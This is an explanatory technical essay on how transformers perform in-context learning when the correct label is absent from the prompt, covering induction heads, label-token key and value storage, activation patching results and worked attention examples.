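# Generalized induction in transformers when the correct label is absent from the prompt

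## In-context learning when the correct label is missing

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task shown by examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed). Someone who wants film reviews sorted into positive and negative can type a few reviews with their verdicts, add one more review without a verdict, and let the model continue the text. Each worked example is a *demonstration*, made of an input $x_i$ and its label $y_i$. The last input is the *query*, $x_q$, whose label the model must predict. With $k$ demonstrations the prompt reads

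$$x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_q$$

and with $k = 0$ researchers call it zero-shot. The labels that a task allows make up its *label space*, which for the reviews is just "positive" and "negative".

Models sometimes give the correct label for a query when no demonstration in the prompt has that label. The best-known explanation of in-context learning, that some part of the network finds a demonstration similar to the query and copies its label, cannot account for these cases. Zhao and Inoue (2025), in *Beyond the Induction Circuit*, trained a small model on artificial data, saw it attend to label tokens even when the correct label was missing, and named the operation "generalized induction". The name suggests that the operation is related to copying, but whether it is depends on what the model moves from those label tokens to the query. Asking that question precisely requires knowing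 what it means to move information inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on it maintains one running vector per token position. This is the *residual stream*. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the network as a stack of layers that read the residual stream and add to it. Each layer has two kinds of component: *attention heads*, which move information from one position to another, and a feedforward block, which processes each position on its own. If $h_t^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

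$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_t^{\ell j} + m_t^{\ell}$$

where $a_t^{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th head and $m_t^{\ell}$ that of its feedforward block. Nothing in this sum overwrites anything. The vector at the position of the word "Nurse" starts as a representation of that word alone, and by the middle of the network it may also hold a good deal that earlier heads have brought there from the words before it.

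After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or *logit*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to one.

An attention head works in two steps, and the difference between them matters a great deal here. For every position the head computes three vectors from the residual stream that its layer receives: a query vector $q = hW_Q$, a key vector $k = hW_K$ and a value vector $v = hW_V$. (The query vector is a piece of the head's internal arithmetic and has nothing to do with the query $x_q$, an unlucky overlap in the field's vocabulary.) Leaving out normalization and the encoding of word order, the head at position $t$ gives each position $i$ up to and including $t$ the weight

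$$\alpha_{t,i} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head then adds to the residual stream at position $t$

$$a_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i\Big) W_O$$

which is a weighted sum of value vectors, passed through one more matrix of learned weights. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ settle where the head reads from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it carries over. A plot of attention weights, the usual picture in papers on this subject, displays only the "where". Two heads with identical weights can transport quite different things.

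The condition $i \le t$ means that information flows only forward through the text. The label tokens come before the query, so what the model stores at their positions cannot depend on the query.

Researchers have two standard ways of finding out what a component does. *Ablation* removes a component's output, or replaces it with its average, to see what depends on that output. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in the run on one prompt with its value from the run on another, to see what information the activation carries. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, for example, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) copied the outputs of selected heads from a run on a task in one programming language into a run in another language. The model then wrote code for the operation requested in the first prompt.

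### The Hinton example

Zhao and Inoue illustrate the puzzle with a prompt about people's occupations, such as "Florence Nightingale: Nurse, Pablo Picasso: Painter, Geoffrey Hinton:". A reader sees that the list pairs people with what they do, knows that Hinton is a computer scientist, and writes "Researcher", a word that doesn't appear in the prompt.

Now take a mechanism that only copies. It compares the query with the demonstrations, puts a weight $\alpha_i$ on the label of each, and gives every possible label $c$ the total weight of the demonstrations that carry it:

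$$S(c) = \sum_{i\,:\,y_i = c} \alpha_i$$

If it finds Hinton a little more like Nightingale than like Picasso, it might put 0.6 on "Nurse" and 0.4 on "Painter". For "Researcher" the sum has no terms. Its score is zero whatever the weights are, so better matching does not help, and neither do more demonstrations of the same sort. Over a whole test set of such prompts the copying mechanism gets every answer wrong. Zhao and Inoue make this argument against explanations that rest on copying alone, and add that real models plainly do not score zero. That is roughly right: Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, found that accuracy falls a long way without the correct label but on average stays above the zero-shot level. (Hakaze Cho and Yufeng Zhao are the same person, publishing under two names.)

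The argument refutes a mechanism that only copies, but it does not show that the copying heads are idle on such prompts, or how whatever replaces them works. It does show that the model needs information from two sources. Hinton's occupation has to come from training, since the prompt does not mention it. The demonstrations have to show that the task is to give his occupation, rather than his nationality or year of birth. Cho and colleagues show that without demonstrations, a model given only "Donald Trump, label:" may well answer "President", which is true of him, when the task is to state his gender. In the Hinton prompt, demonstrations with the wrong occupations would still have helped the model identify the task, as long as the labels were occupations.

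In some tasks, the correct label is necessarily missing from the demonstrations. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, call a task *extractive* if the model can take the answer from the input and *abstractive* if it must produce a new one. For example, the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" calls for "Cairo", which could not be the correct label for any other country. Many people share an occupation, however, so the prompt above could have included Marie Curie with the label "Researcher". In tasks with only a few labels, the correct one will usually appear in the demonstrations, so anyone who wants to rule out copying must exclude it deliberately.

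In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (2025), Hakaze Cho and colleagues took a dataset with six classes and gave each query four demonstrations, all with labels different from the query's. With six classes, such a prompt can still show a fair sample of the possible labels. In a two-class dataset, if the query is a positive review, every demonstration must be negative, so the prompt contains no example of the other label. The same rule therefore produces tasks of very different difficulty, and a low score on a two-class dataset may only mean that the model had no way to know what the other label was.

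### Which label is missing

Zhao and Inoue define the situation as one in which the query's ground-truth label does not appear in the context. Each $y_i$ in their data is the correct label of its $x_i$. When they later introduce their new term, they write that "no ground-truth labels are presented in the context". This refers only to the query's label, but a reader could take it to mean that the demonstrations had wrong labels, or none, because "ground truth" in machine learning ordinarily means the correct annotation of an example.

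The names for this situation are not very clear either. Zhao and Inoue call it "out-of-domain", although the query comes from the same source as the demonstrations. Şahin and colleagues call it "target-excluded", and Cho and colleagues call it the "unseen label scenario". The last name is the clearest, so we will use "unseen-label setting" from here on. Two other kinds of prompt are easily confused with this setting, and the Hinton example can be rewritten to fit each.

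| Prompt | Demonstrations before "Geoffrey Hinton:" | Does "Researcher" appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Florence Nightingale: Nurse; Marie Curie: Researcher | Often, with a person it fits |
| Unseen-label | Florence Nightingale: Nurse; Pablo Picasso: Painter | Never |
| Random-label | Florence Nightingale: Researcher; Pablo Picasso: Nurse | Often, with a person picked by chance |
| Unlabelled | Florence Nightingale; Pablo Picasso | No label appears |

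*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt, and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the label space. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models. This result does not show that models can do without the correct label, because random labelling rarely removes it from the prompt. With 16 random draws, the correct label is absent from only one prompt in $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ if there are two possible labels, and from only about 5% of prompts if there are six. A mechanism that copies labels from the prompt could therefore still produce the right answer. Cho and colleagues tested both random labels and prompts without the correct label on Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. Accuracy over six datasets averaged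 71% with ordinary demonstrations, 64% with random labels and 15% with the correct label absent.

(The 2022 result also has its exceptions. Min and colleagues report one pairing of model and dataset that lost nearly 14 points, and they cite later work in which systematically inverted labels did serious damage.)

In another experiment, Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random English words, so the demonstrations no longer showed the label space. Models that predict the label directly from the input did 5 to 16 points worse than with random labels from the proper set. So a label that is wrong for its own input can still help the model, because it belongs to the same set as the right answer. "Nurse" could help with Hinton in the same way. However, the experiment measured only outputs, so it doesn't show how the model uses the label space.

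In the unseen-label setting, every demonstration has its label, so the model has label tokens to attend to. Other work has studied demonstrations without labels. In Min and colleagues' experiments, models given only the inputs performed about as well as they did with no demonstrations, or worse. Unlabelled inputs can help when combined with labelled ones. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified two-class task, that one layer of linear attention (attention without the softmax) gains nothing from the unlabelled inputs, but a deeper model can use them to improve its estimate of how the classes differ.

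### The question about copying

The formulas above make it possible to say exactly what would count as copying. By way of one head, and ignoring what later layers do with the result, a label token at position $i$ contributes

$$\alpha_{t,i}\; h_i\, W_V W_O W_U[c]$$

to the logit of a candidate answer $c$ at the final position $t$, where $h_i$ is the residual stream that the head reads at the label token and $W_U[c]$ is the column of $W_U$ that belongs to $c$. In ordinary copying this number is large when $c$ is the very token at position $i$: attention to "Nurse" raises "Nurse". In the Hinton prompt that would push the model towards a wrong answer, and more attention would only push harder.

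For attention to "Nurse" to favour "Researcher", the head has to carry over something other than the word's identity. It may well be able to, since $h_i$ also contains whatever earlier layers have added at that position. This may include information about occupations in general, or about the input that came before the label. But the model computes $h_i$ before it reaches the query, so $h_i$ cannot contain the result of looking up "Geoffrey Hinton". The name can change the weights $\alpha_{t,i}$, and so the proportions in which the head mixes information from the label positions, but not the information itself.

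Zhao and Inoue found that, in their better-performing model, the query's position attended mainly to a label token, even though the correct label was not in the prompt. Attention weights don't show what the head wrote after attending to that token. It may have copied part of the information stored at the label's position, such as the kind of answer wanted. It may have transformed that information into something new, or passed on nothing that the prediction needed. So it is unclear whether the model copies anything when the correct label is missing and, if it does, what it copies.

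## How induction heads copy repeated tokens

An *induction head* is an attention head that predicts the next token by copying from earlier text. If B came after A earlier and A has just occurred again, the head predicts that B comes next. This rule is usually written $A\,B \dots A \rightarrow B$. It works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training, so the head does not need a stored list of pairs. A labelled prompt has the same form when the query repeats an earlier input, with A as the input and B as its label.

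### The two-layer circuit

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Together they work in three steps.

1. From every position, a *previous-token head* attends to the position just before. At B it reads A, and it adds a record of A's identity to the residual stream there. The vector at B's position now contains B itself and, in other directions of the same vector, the information that A came before it.
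2. At the second A, the induction head computes its query vector from A. It computes its key vectors from the records that the previous-token head left, so the key at each position describes the token before that position. The key at B matches the query, and B's position receives most of the attention.
3. The value vector at B describes B and leaves out the record of A. The head writes this to the residual stream at the second A, where the matrix $W_U$ turns it into a higher logit for B.

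A single layer cannot do this, because a head computes the weight between two positions only from the vectors at those positions. In the first layer, the vector at B contains only B and its position in the text. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that B and the second A have no information in common at that stage. A first-layer head could match the second A with the first A, but it could copy only A from there.

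Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head's key at a position mix in the key of the position before, which supplies the record of A without an earlier head. One-layer transformers with this change learned to make much better use of earlier text, which ordinary one-layer transformers hardly do. (There is also a second way to build the circuit. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the same researchers saw signs that an earlier head brings the *position* of the first A to the second A, and that the induction head then attends one place further on. This too takes two layers.)

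### A worked example

This example uses the sequence "plum nine oak four plum" and a vocabulary of these four words plus "six". The numbers below are invented. The previous-token head has already stored the preceding token at each position, and the induction head is at the second "plum".

| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Attention from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | start of text | 0.05 |
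| 2 | nine | plum | 0.80 |
| 3 | oak | nine | 0.05 |
| 4 | four | oak | 0.05 |
| 5 | plum | four | 0.05 |

Only position 2 has a record that matches "plum". If its score is $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ higher than each of the other four scores, the softmax gives position 2 a weight of $16/20 = 0.80$ and each other position a weight of $1/20$.

Suppose that full attention to a token would add 5 to that token's logit, and that all logits are otherwise zero. Then "nine" gains $0.80 \times 5 = 4$. "Plum" occurs twice and gains $0.10 \times 5 = 0.5$, "oak" and "four" gain 0.25 each, and "six" gains nothing. The probability of "nine" is

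$$P(\text{nine}) = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + e^{0.5} + 2e^{0.25} + e^{0}} \approx 0.91$$

against 0.20 without the head. "Six" falls from 0.20 to 0.017, although the head wrote nothing about it, because probabilities have to add up to one.

Now suppose "six" is the right answer and other parts of the model add 3 to its logit. Without the induction head, "six" would have a probability of 83%. With it, "six" gets 25% and "nine" gets 69%. A real example appears in the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that a model became worse at predicting that "Potter" during the part of training when its induction heads formed.

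### Matching and copying are separate properties

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties it shows on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. The first is *prefix matching*, which means the head attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token. The second is *copying*, which means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Randomness matters because in ordinary text a head could score well just by attending to words that plausibly come next.

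Prefix matching depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and copying on $W_V$ and $W_O$, so a head can have either property without the other. One-layer transformers contain many heads that copy but cannot match prefixes. Heads that match prefixes but don't copy are more important for the unseen-label setting. Among the heads that Olsson and colleagues selected from a model with 13 billion parameters, one that repeats text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying, while one that contributes to translation scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. They still count the translation head as an induction head and describe all their examples as scoring highly on both tests, which is hard to reconcile with a copying score of 0.20. They guess that later layers process this head's output further. Someone who saw only its attention pattern on repeated text would mistake it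 for a literal copier.

### Evidence in small and large models

Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, in transformers with two layers and no feedforward blocks. These models were small enough that the researchers could work out the mechanism from the weights. One term in the induction head's attention score compares the current token with the token before each earlier position, and the output matrices raise the logit of the token the head attends to.

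Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They followed 34 models through training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than by accuracy on labelled demonstrations. In every model with more than one layer, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 within a short window early in training, and induction heads appeared in the same window. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times the probability at the 500th position that it does at the 50th.

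Olsson and colleagues also found causal evidence in small models. When they removed heads one at a time from small models without feedforward blocks, they found that almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with feedforward blocks, the same procedure showed that induction heads contribute, but they call the evidence only suggestive on whether these heads account for most of the in-context learning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently confirmed the basic circuit. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis reports that his group replaced a previous-token head's attention with an exact "one position back" pattern and recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. Replacing the induction head's attention with a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and extending the rule to matches of two tokens in a row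 recovered another 10%.

Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, because the compute required grows faster than model size. The case for those models rests mainly on timing, which is weak evidence. Other kinds of head that also need two layers could have formed in the same period and contributed more to in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues suggest. So the 2022 results establish the circuit and its importance in small models, and make it plausible that large models rely on it too.

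### How the circuit forms during training

Later studies used tasks closer to labelled demonstrations. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images of handwritten characters followed by a query image. The query repeated one of the two images, and the labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could succeed only by finding the matching image and copying its label.

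At first the models settled at about 50% accuracy. Guessing among the five possible labels would give 20%, so the models had learned to pick one of the two labels in the prompt, but not which of them was correct. Then accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. To find out why the change was so sudden, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values from the start of training and watched how the rest developed. The three parts they identified were the previous-token head, the matching of query to key, and the copying of the label to the output. Each one improved smoothly when the other two were already in place. When all three had to develop together, progress stalled and then jumped, because each is of little use without the others.

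The experiment also confirms that matching and copying are distinct skills. Increasing the number of image classes slowed only matching, while increasing the number of labels slowed only copying.

Singh and colleagues also warn that ablating one head at a time can miss a component that matters. Their models had several induction heads, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the weaker ones together made up for it. Yet the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy on its own.

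Muşat and colleagues worked out the order in which the parts of an induction head develop. They simplified the model until three numbers could describe the head: how strongly each label attends to the item before it, how strongly the query attends to the label whose recorded item matches, and how strongly the model outputs what it has retrieved. The output strength develops first. An untrained attention layer averages over everything in the context, and with $N$ item–label pairs this average includes a small share of the correct label, so outputting the average lowers the loss. Attending to the right label then lowers the loss further, so the query's attention develops second. Each label's attention to the item before it develops last, and the whole process takes time proportional to $N^2$. The proof assumes, among other things, that only these three numbers can change and that all inputs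 are at right angles to each other, but the order fits the plateau that Singh and colleagues saw, where models first output some label from the prompt and only later the right one.

In both studies the correct label was always in the prompt, so training always rewarded copying.

### Earlier meanings of "generalized" induction

Zhao and Inoue were not the first to extend the idea of an induction head, and one earlier extension has almost the same name as theirs. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, describe a "generalized induction head" for sequences in which each token depends on several earlier ones, say the tokens one and three places back. The first attention layer gathers the recent tokens at each position, and a feedforward block selects the set of places that is most useful for prediction. Including more places makes a match more informative but also rarer,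 and the selection balances the two. The second attention layer then finds the positions whose history agrees with the current one at the selected places. If there are $m$ of them, the output is

$$y = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l\,\in\,\text{matches}} x_l$$

where $x_l$ is a vector with a one for the token at position $l$ and zeros elsewhere. With no match at all, the head averages over the earlier tokens regardless of their history. Either way the output is an average of tokens from the prompt, so a missing token gets a probability of exactly zero. Only the matching is more general than in the classic circuit.

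Olsson and colleagues described a looser extension, $A^*B^* \dots A \rightarrow B$, where $A^*$ merely resembles A and $B^*$ resembles B. One of their examples relaxes only the match between $A^*$ and A. They wrote lines such as "April fish" and "grey bird", each followed by a number for its type (month and animal, colour and animal, and so on). At the end of "January bird", one head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. In tests on similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions. Labelled demonstrations usually require this kind of matching by type, but here the number that the head promotes is already in the prompt.

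The translation head also relaxes the requirement that the output copy an earlier token. It attends to a word in one language and helps produce the corresponding word in another, which may not have appeared yet. The evidence is one head's behaviour on sample text, and Olsson and colleagues offer it only as a sign of what is possible.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. It uses activation patching to look for heads that copy whole words at once. For example, "waxwing" takes up three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that raises the probability of "ax" while "w" is still the next token to copy is probably carrying the entire word. These *concept induction heads* tend to attend to the last token of the word they are about to copy, where models usually store its meaning,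 whereas ordinary "token" induction heads attend to the next token to copy.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group of heads. In Meta's Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still repeat nonsense. Removing token heads ruined its ability to repeat nonsense but left its ability to translate intact. Without its 32 strongest token heads, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Two of the other models gave similar results, but the effects of removing token heads from the fourth, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

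| Head | What it matches | What it writes | Can it favour a word absent from the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic induction head | An identical earlier token | The token that came next | No |
| Head of Chen and colleagues | A selected set of preceding tokens | The average of the tokens that came next | No |
| Pattern-matching head of Olsson and colleagues | A line of the same type | The number after that line | No |
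| Translation head of Olsson and colleagues | The corresponding place in another language | Material for a translation | Apparently |
| Concept head of Feucht and colleagues | Earlier context that repeats (in the tests, random tokens) | The meaning of a whole word | Yes, if its meaning is tied to a word in the prompt |

When translating, a model can copy a word's meaning from the prompt and still produce a word that the prompt does not contain. For example, a concept head that attends to "Nurse" could help the model write "infirmière", the French for "nurse". In the Hinton example, however, the meaning of "Researcher" is not in the prompt. "Researcher" isn't a translation or synonym of "Nurse" or "Painter", and no fixed relation, such as that between opposites, links it to either word.

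## How label tokens store the class of their inputs

The classic induction circuit works when the query repeats an earlier input. Muşat and colleagues left the feedforward blocks out of their model because finding an exact repeat doesn't need them. But a prompt of restaurant reviews rarely contains the same review twice. "The soup was cold" and "I want my money back" have no words in common, yet if the prompt labels the first "negative", the model should give the second the same label. An induction head could do this if the record at the label's position described the class of the preceding input instead of the exact preceding token. Language models do seem to store such a record, though researchers disagree about how it gets there and how much of the answer depends on it.

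### From the input to the label token

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that a model's early layers collect information about each demonstration at its label word, and that later layers use that information to make the prediction. They formed this hypothesis using a saliency score, which combines attention weights with their estimated effect on the model's error. They tested it on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, using four classification tasks and one demonstration per class.

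When the researchers blocked all attention from the label words to the text before them in the first five layers, the models' answers changed a good deal. Blocking it in the last five layers, or blocking attention from randomly chosen other words instead, changed little. They also compared the model's answer with the attention that each label word received from the final position. In the deep layers, this attention predicted the answer with a score of almost 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found the same pattern in LLaMA-33B when they replaced the labels of a sentiment task with "A" and "B", so label words gather information from the text before them regardless of what the labels mean.

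In a compression experiment, Wang and colleagues discarded the demonstrations and kept only the activations that the model had computed at the label words and at the fixed parts of the template, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". GPT-J's accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. When they instead kept the same words as plain text, so that the model processed them without ever seeing the reviews, accuracy fell to 40.8%. The activations therefore held information about the inputs that the words do not. Replacing the label activations with those of random other words gave an accuracy of 31.5%, although the best of twenty random choices came close to the original label activations, at 52.3%.

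However, the label activations alone were not enough. Without the template activations, the model favoured common words like "the" over any label. Wang and colleagues suspect that the template helps the model determine what kind of output to produce. If so, a model in the unseen-label setting may get some of the information it needs from positions that hold no label.

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* that the model gathers information about the input one token before the label, at the colon in a template such as "Label: positive". They compared the vectors at each position in Llama 3 and Falcon models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to the output of a separate model built to represent whole sentences, and the vectors at the colon matched most closely. They derived a three-step circuit from this and other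 measurements.

1. *Encode.* The position of the colon gathers the meaning of the input before it. This happens for every demonstration and for the query.
2. *Merge.* Attention heads copy this representation from the colon to the label token, which then holds both the label and a description of the input.
3. *Retrieve and copy.* At the query's colon, other heads look for label tokens whose description resembles the query, and copy what they find.

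Merging and retrieving together form an induction circuit that matches inputs by meaning. The merging heads copy just as much when the label is wrong for its input, and they copy from each token to the next throughout the text, not only at labels. Retrieval is also less selective than the description suggests, since more than half of the heads that attended strongly to label tokens did not favour the correct labels.

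Cho, Kato and colleagues then cut the connections that each step needs, in every layer of Llama 3 8B. With four demonstrations and no cuts, the model's accuracy averaged 68.6% over six datasets. Cutting the connections from the demonstration texts to their colons lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points, and cutting those from the label tokens to the query lowered it by 10. Random cuts of the same size lowered it by less than 2. But cutting the connections from the colons to the labels lowered it by only 3 points, which is surprisingly little if retrieval depends on what the merging step writes to the labels. And with no direct attention from the query to the labels, the model still scored 58%, against 51% with no demonstrations, so the demonstrations also reach the query in other ways. One possibility is that the query's colon attends to the earlier colons, where the model has already computed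 predictions for the demonstrations. Cho, Kato and colleagues call their circuit dominant, but these figures fit better with its being one important route among several.

### A key and a value at each label

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) describe in much more detail what a label position holds. They studied three base models, which are trained only to continue text: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts list short sentences of two classes, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar". Training could not have taught a model that "foo" means a compliment, so it has to get the mapping from the prompt. They measure the *margin*, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

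The residual stream at a label token can be described as one cell of a memory. The cell's *value* stores the label, and its *key* stores the class of the preceding sentence. Heads that read from the label tokens match on the class through $W_K$ and copy the label through $W_V$.

To separate the two, Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect and patched activations from one into the other. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt changes the values but not the classes. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class changes a key and keeps the label the same. The table gives the effect on Qwen3-4B's margin, in nats, of the whole change and of patches limited to the eight heads that read the labels most sharply.

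| Change to the prompt | Whole change | Patching the eight heads' values | Patching the eight heads' keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

The label exchange acts through the values and the sentence change acts through the keys. In both cases the patch for the other side moves the answer slightly in the wrong direction. Eight heads carry only part of each effect because many more take part. Patching the values of all heads in layers 21 to 29 (of 36) reproduced 86% of the label exchange. (Patching keys and values in every layer reproduces all of it, but this would be true of any transformer, trained or not.)

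As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with a different one of the same class and length. The margin changed by only 0.08 nats, and no patch from that prompt changed it by more than 0.06. So whatever else the label position may store about its sentence, only the class affected the answer in this task.

The separation is clearest in Qwen, where patching layers 21 to 29 at the label tokens reproduced −2.35 of the −2.87 nats caused by the sentence change. Gao and Gao describe this patch as keys only in their main text but as keys and values in their table of effects, so the eight-head result is better evidence. In Llama, the sentence change moved the margin by only −0.23 nats, and the experiments patched keys and values together. These patches do show that the effect is confined to the middle layers, where the model should write the key if the account is right.

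About twenty *writer heads* in the middle layers store the class in the label token. According to Gao and Gao, these heads attend from the label token to the words of its own sentence. This agrees better with Wang and colleagues' account than with the one in which the class passes through the colon, and the difference could be due to the models, the templates or the methods. No single writer head accounted for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of them had no more impact than removing six random heads.

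The writers can only store a class that the model has already recognised. For classes such as "the number of letters is even" or rules about the third letter of a word, the models never learned to use the labels, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. A linear readout could not find these classes in the models' activations. When Gao and Gao wrote the class into the label positions and the query by hand, accuracy on these prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

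### Readers, a gate and brakes

In Qwen, about ninety *reader heads* in the upper layers attend from the final arrow to the label tokens. They compare the query's class with the class stored at each label token and copy the labels that match, so they are induction heads that match on class. Removing twenty of them reduced performance by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect (+0.02). No single reader head accounted for more than 0.09 nats. Each head's attention pattern distinguishes the classes, but no head writes more than about 0.2 nats of the answer, so the model needs many of them to produce a clear preference.

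The readers are not always active. Softmax makes each head distribute all of its attention, so heads with nothing useful to read usually put it on one position, called an *attention sink*, which is often the first token. Gao and Gao found a signal at the final arrow that lowers the sink's attention score, which lets the readers attend to other positions. The signal depends on whether any label in the prompt has occurred twice. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

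When Gao and Gao added this *gate* signal to prompts in which no label repeats, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the score of the matching labels in three strong readers. Random signals of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats. The source of the signal is less certain. In Qwen, sixteen early heads that detect repeated tokens account for about half of it, and Gao and Gao don't know where the rest comes from. In the other two models, removing such heads changed the signal, but the answers did not change in the way the account predicts. The gate is also much weaker in Llama, which still answered with a label on 67% of prompts without a repeat, compared with 10% for Qwen.

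Another group of 24 heads in Qwen, the *brakes*, suppresses the most recent label. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing random heads raised it by 0.22. The brakes seem to exist to offset the readers' bias towards labels near the end of the prompt, and without them the model prefers whichever label came last. In a prompt without the correct label, suppressing the most recent label would help the correct one only as much as it helps every other word in the vocabulary.

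### A formula for attention to matching labels

Gao and Gao summarise each reader's attention in a formula. Let $N$ be the number of demonstrations and $n_m$ the number whose class matches the query. Let $L$ be the attention score of a matching label token and $L_{\text{sink}}$ that of the first position, on a scale where a non-matching label token scores 0. All remaining tokens together contribute $n_{\text{rest}}$. If $A$ is the contribution of the matching labels and $B$ that of everything else, the share of attention that goes to matching labels is

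$$m = \frac{A}{A + B}, \qquad A = n_m e^{L}, \qquad B = e^{L_{\text{sink}}} + n_{\text{rest}} + (N - n_m)$$

The algebra only restates what a softmax does. The empirical claim is that the same few constants describe a head as the number of matches changes.

Suppose a prompt has twelve demonstrations, six complaints and six compliments, and the query is a complaint. Take a reader with $e^{L} = 20$, $e^{L_{\text{sink}}} = 24$ and $n_{\text{rest}} = 6$ (these constants are invented). The matching labels contribute $6 \times 20 = 120$ to the denominator and the other labels contribute 6, so

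$$m = \frac{120}{120 + 6 + 6 + 24} = \frac{120}{156} \approx 0.77$$

This is typical of the sharpest reading heads Gao and Gao measured, which put 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention on matching labels when there were two classes. The next table uses the same constants with fewer matches.

| Matching demonstrations, of 12 | Matching labels | Other labels | First position | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
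| 6 | 77% | 4% | 15% | 4% |
| 1 | 33% | 18% | 39% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 29% | 57% | 14% |

Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two to six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of the 140 Qwen heads that put at least 3% of their attention on labels, and for 124 of the 125 such heads in Llama. The same constants predicted attention in prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

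The formula's predictions failed on longer prompts. With eighteen demonstrations, the median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, about twice the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set in advance, and the formula nearly always predicted too much attention to matching labels. Each head gave the matching labels a roughly fixed total amount of attention, so each label received less when there were more of them. One Qwen reader put 18% of its attention on the matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine. The formula describes these heads well within one prompt length, but not in general.

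### When no demonstration matches

In the last row of the table, which corresponds to the unseen-label setting, all twelve demonstrations are compliments, the query is a complaint, and $n_m = 0$. The numerator is then zero for any choice of constants, so the reader's attention goes to labels of the wrong class, to the sink or to other tokens. If the reader copies only the identity of a label token, it can favour a wrong answer or have almost no effect, but it cannot supply the missing label. This is an inference from the account, because Gao and Gao did not test prompts without a matching demonstration. The split between wrong labels and the sink depends on how well the formula fits, although the zero does not. Given the failure at eighteen demonstrations, the 29% and 57% are only illustrative.

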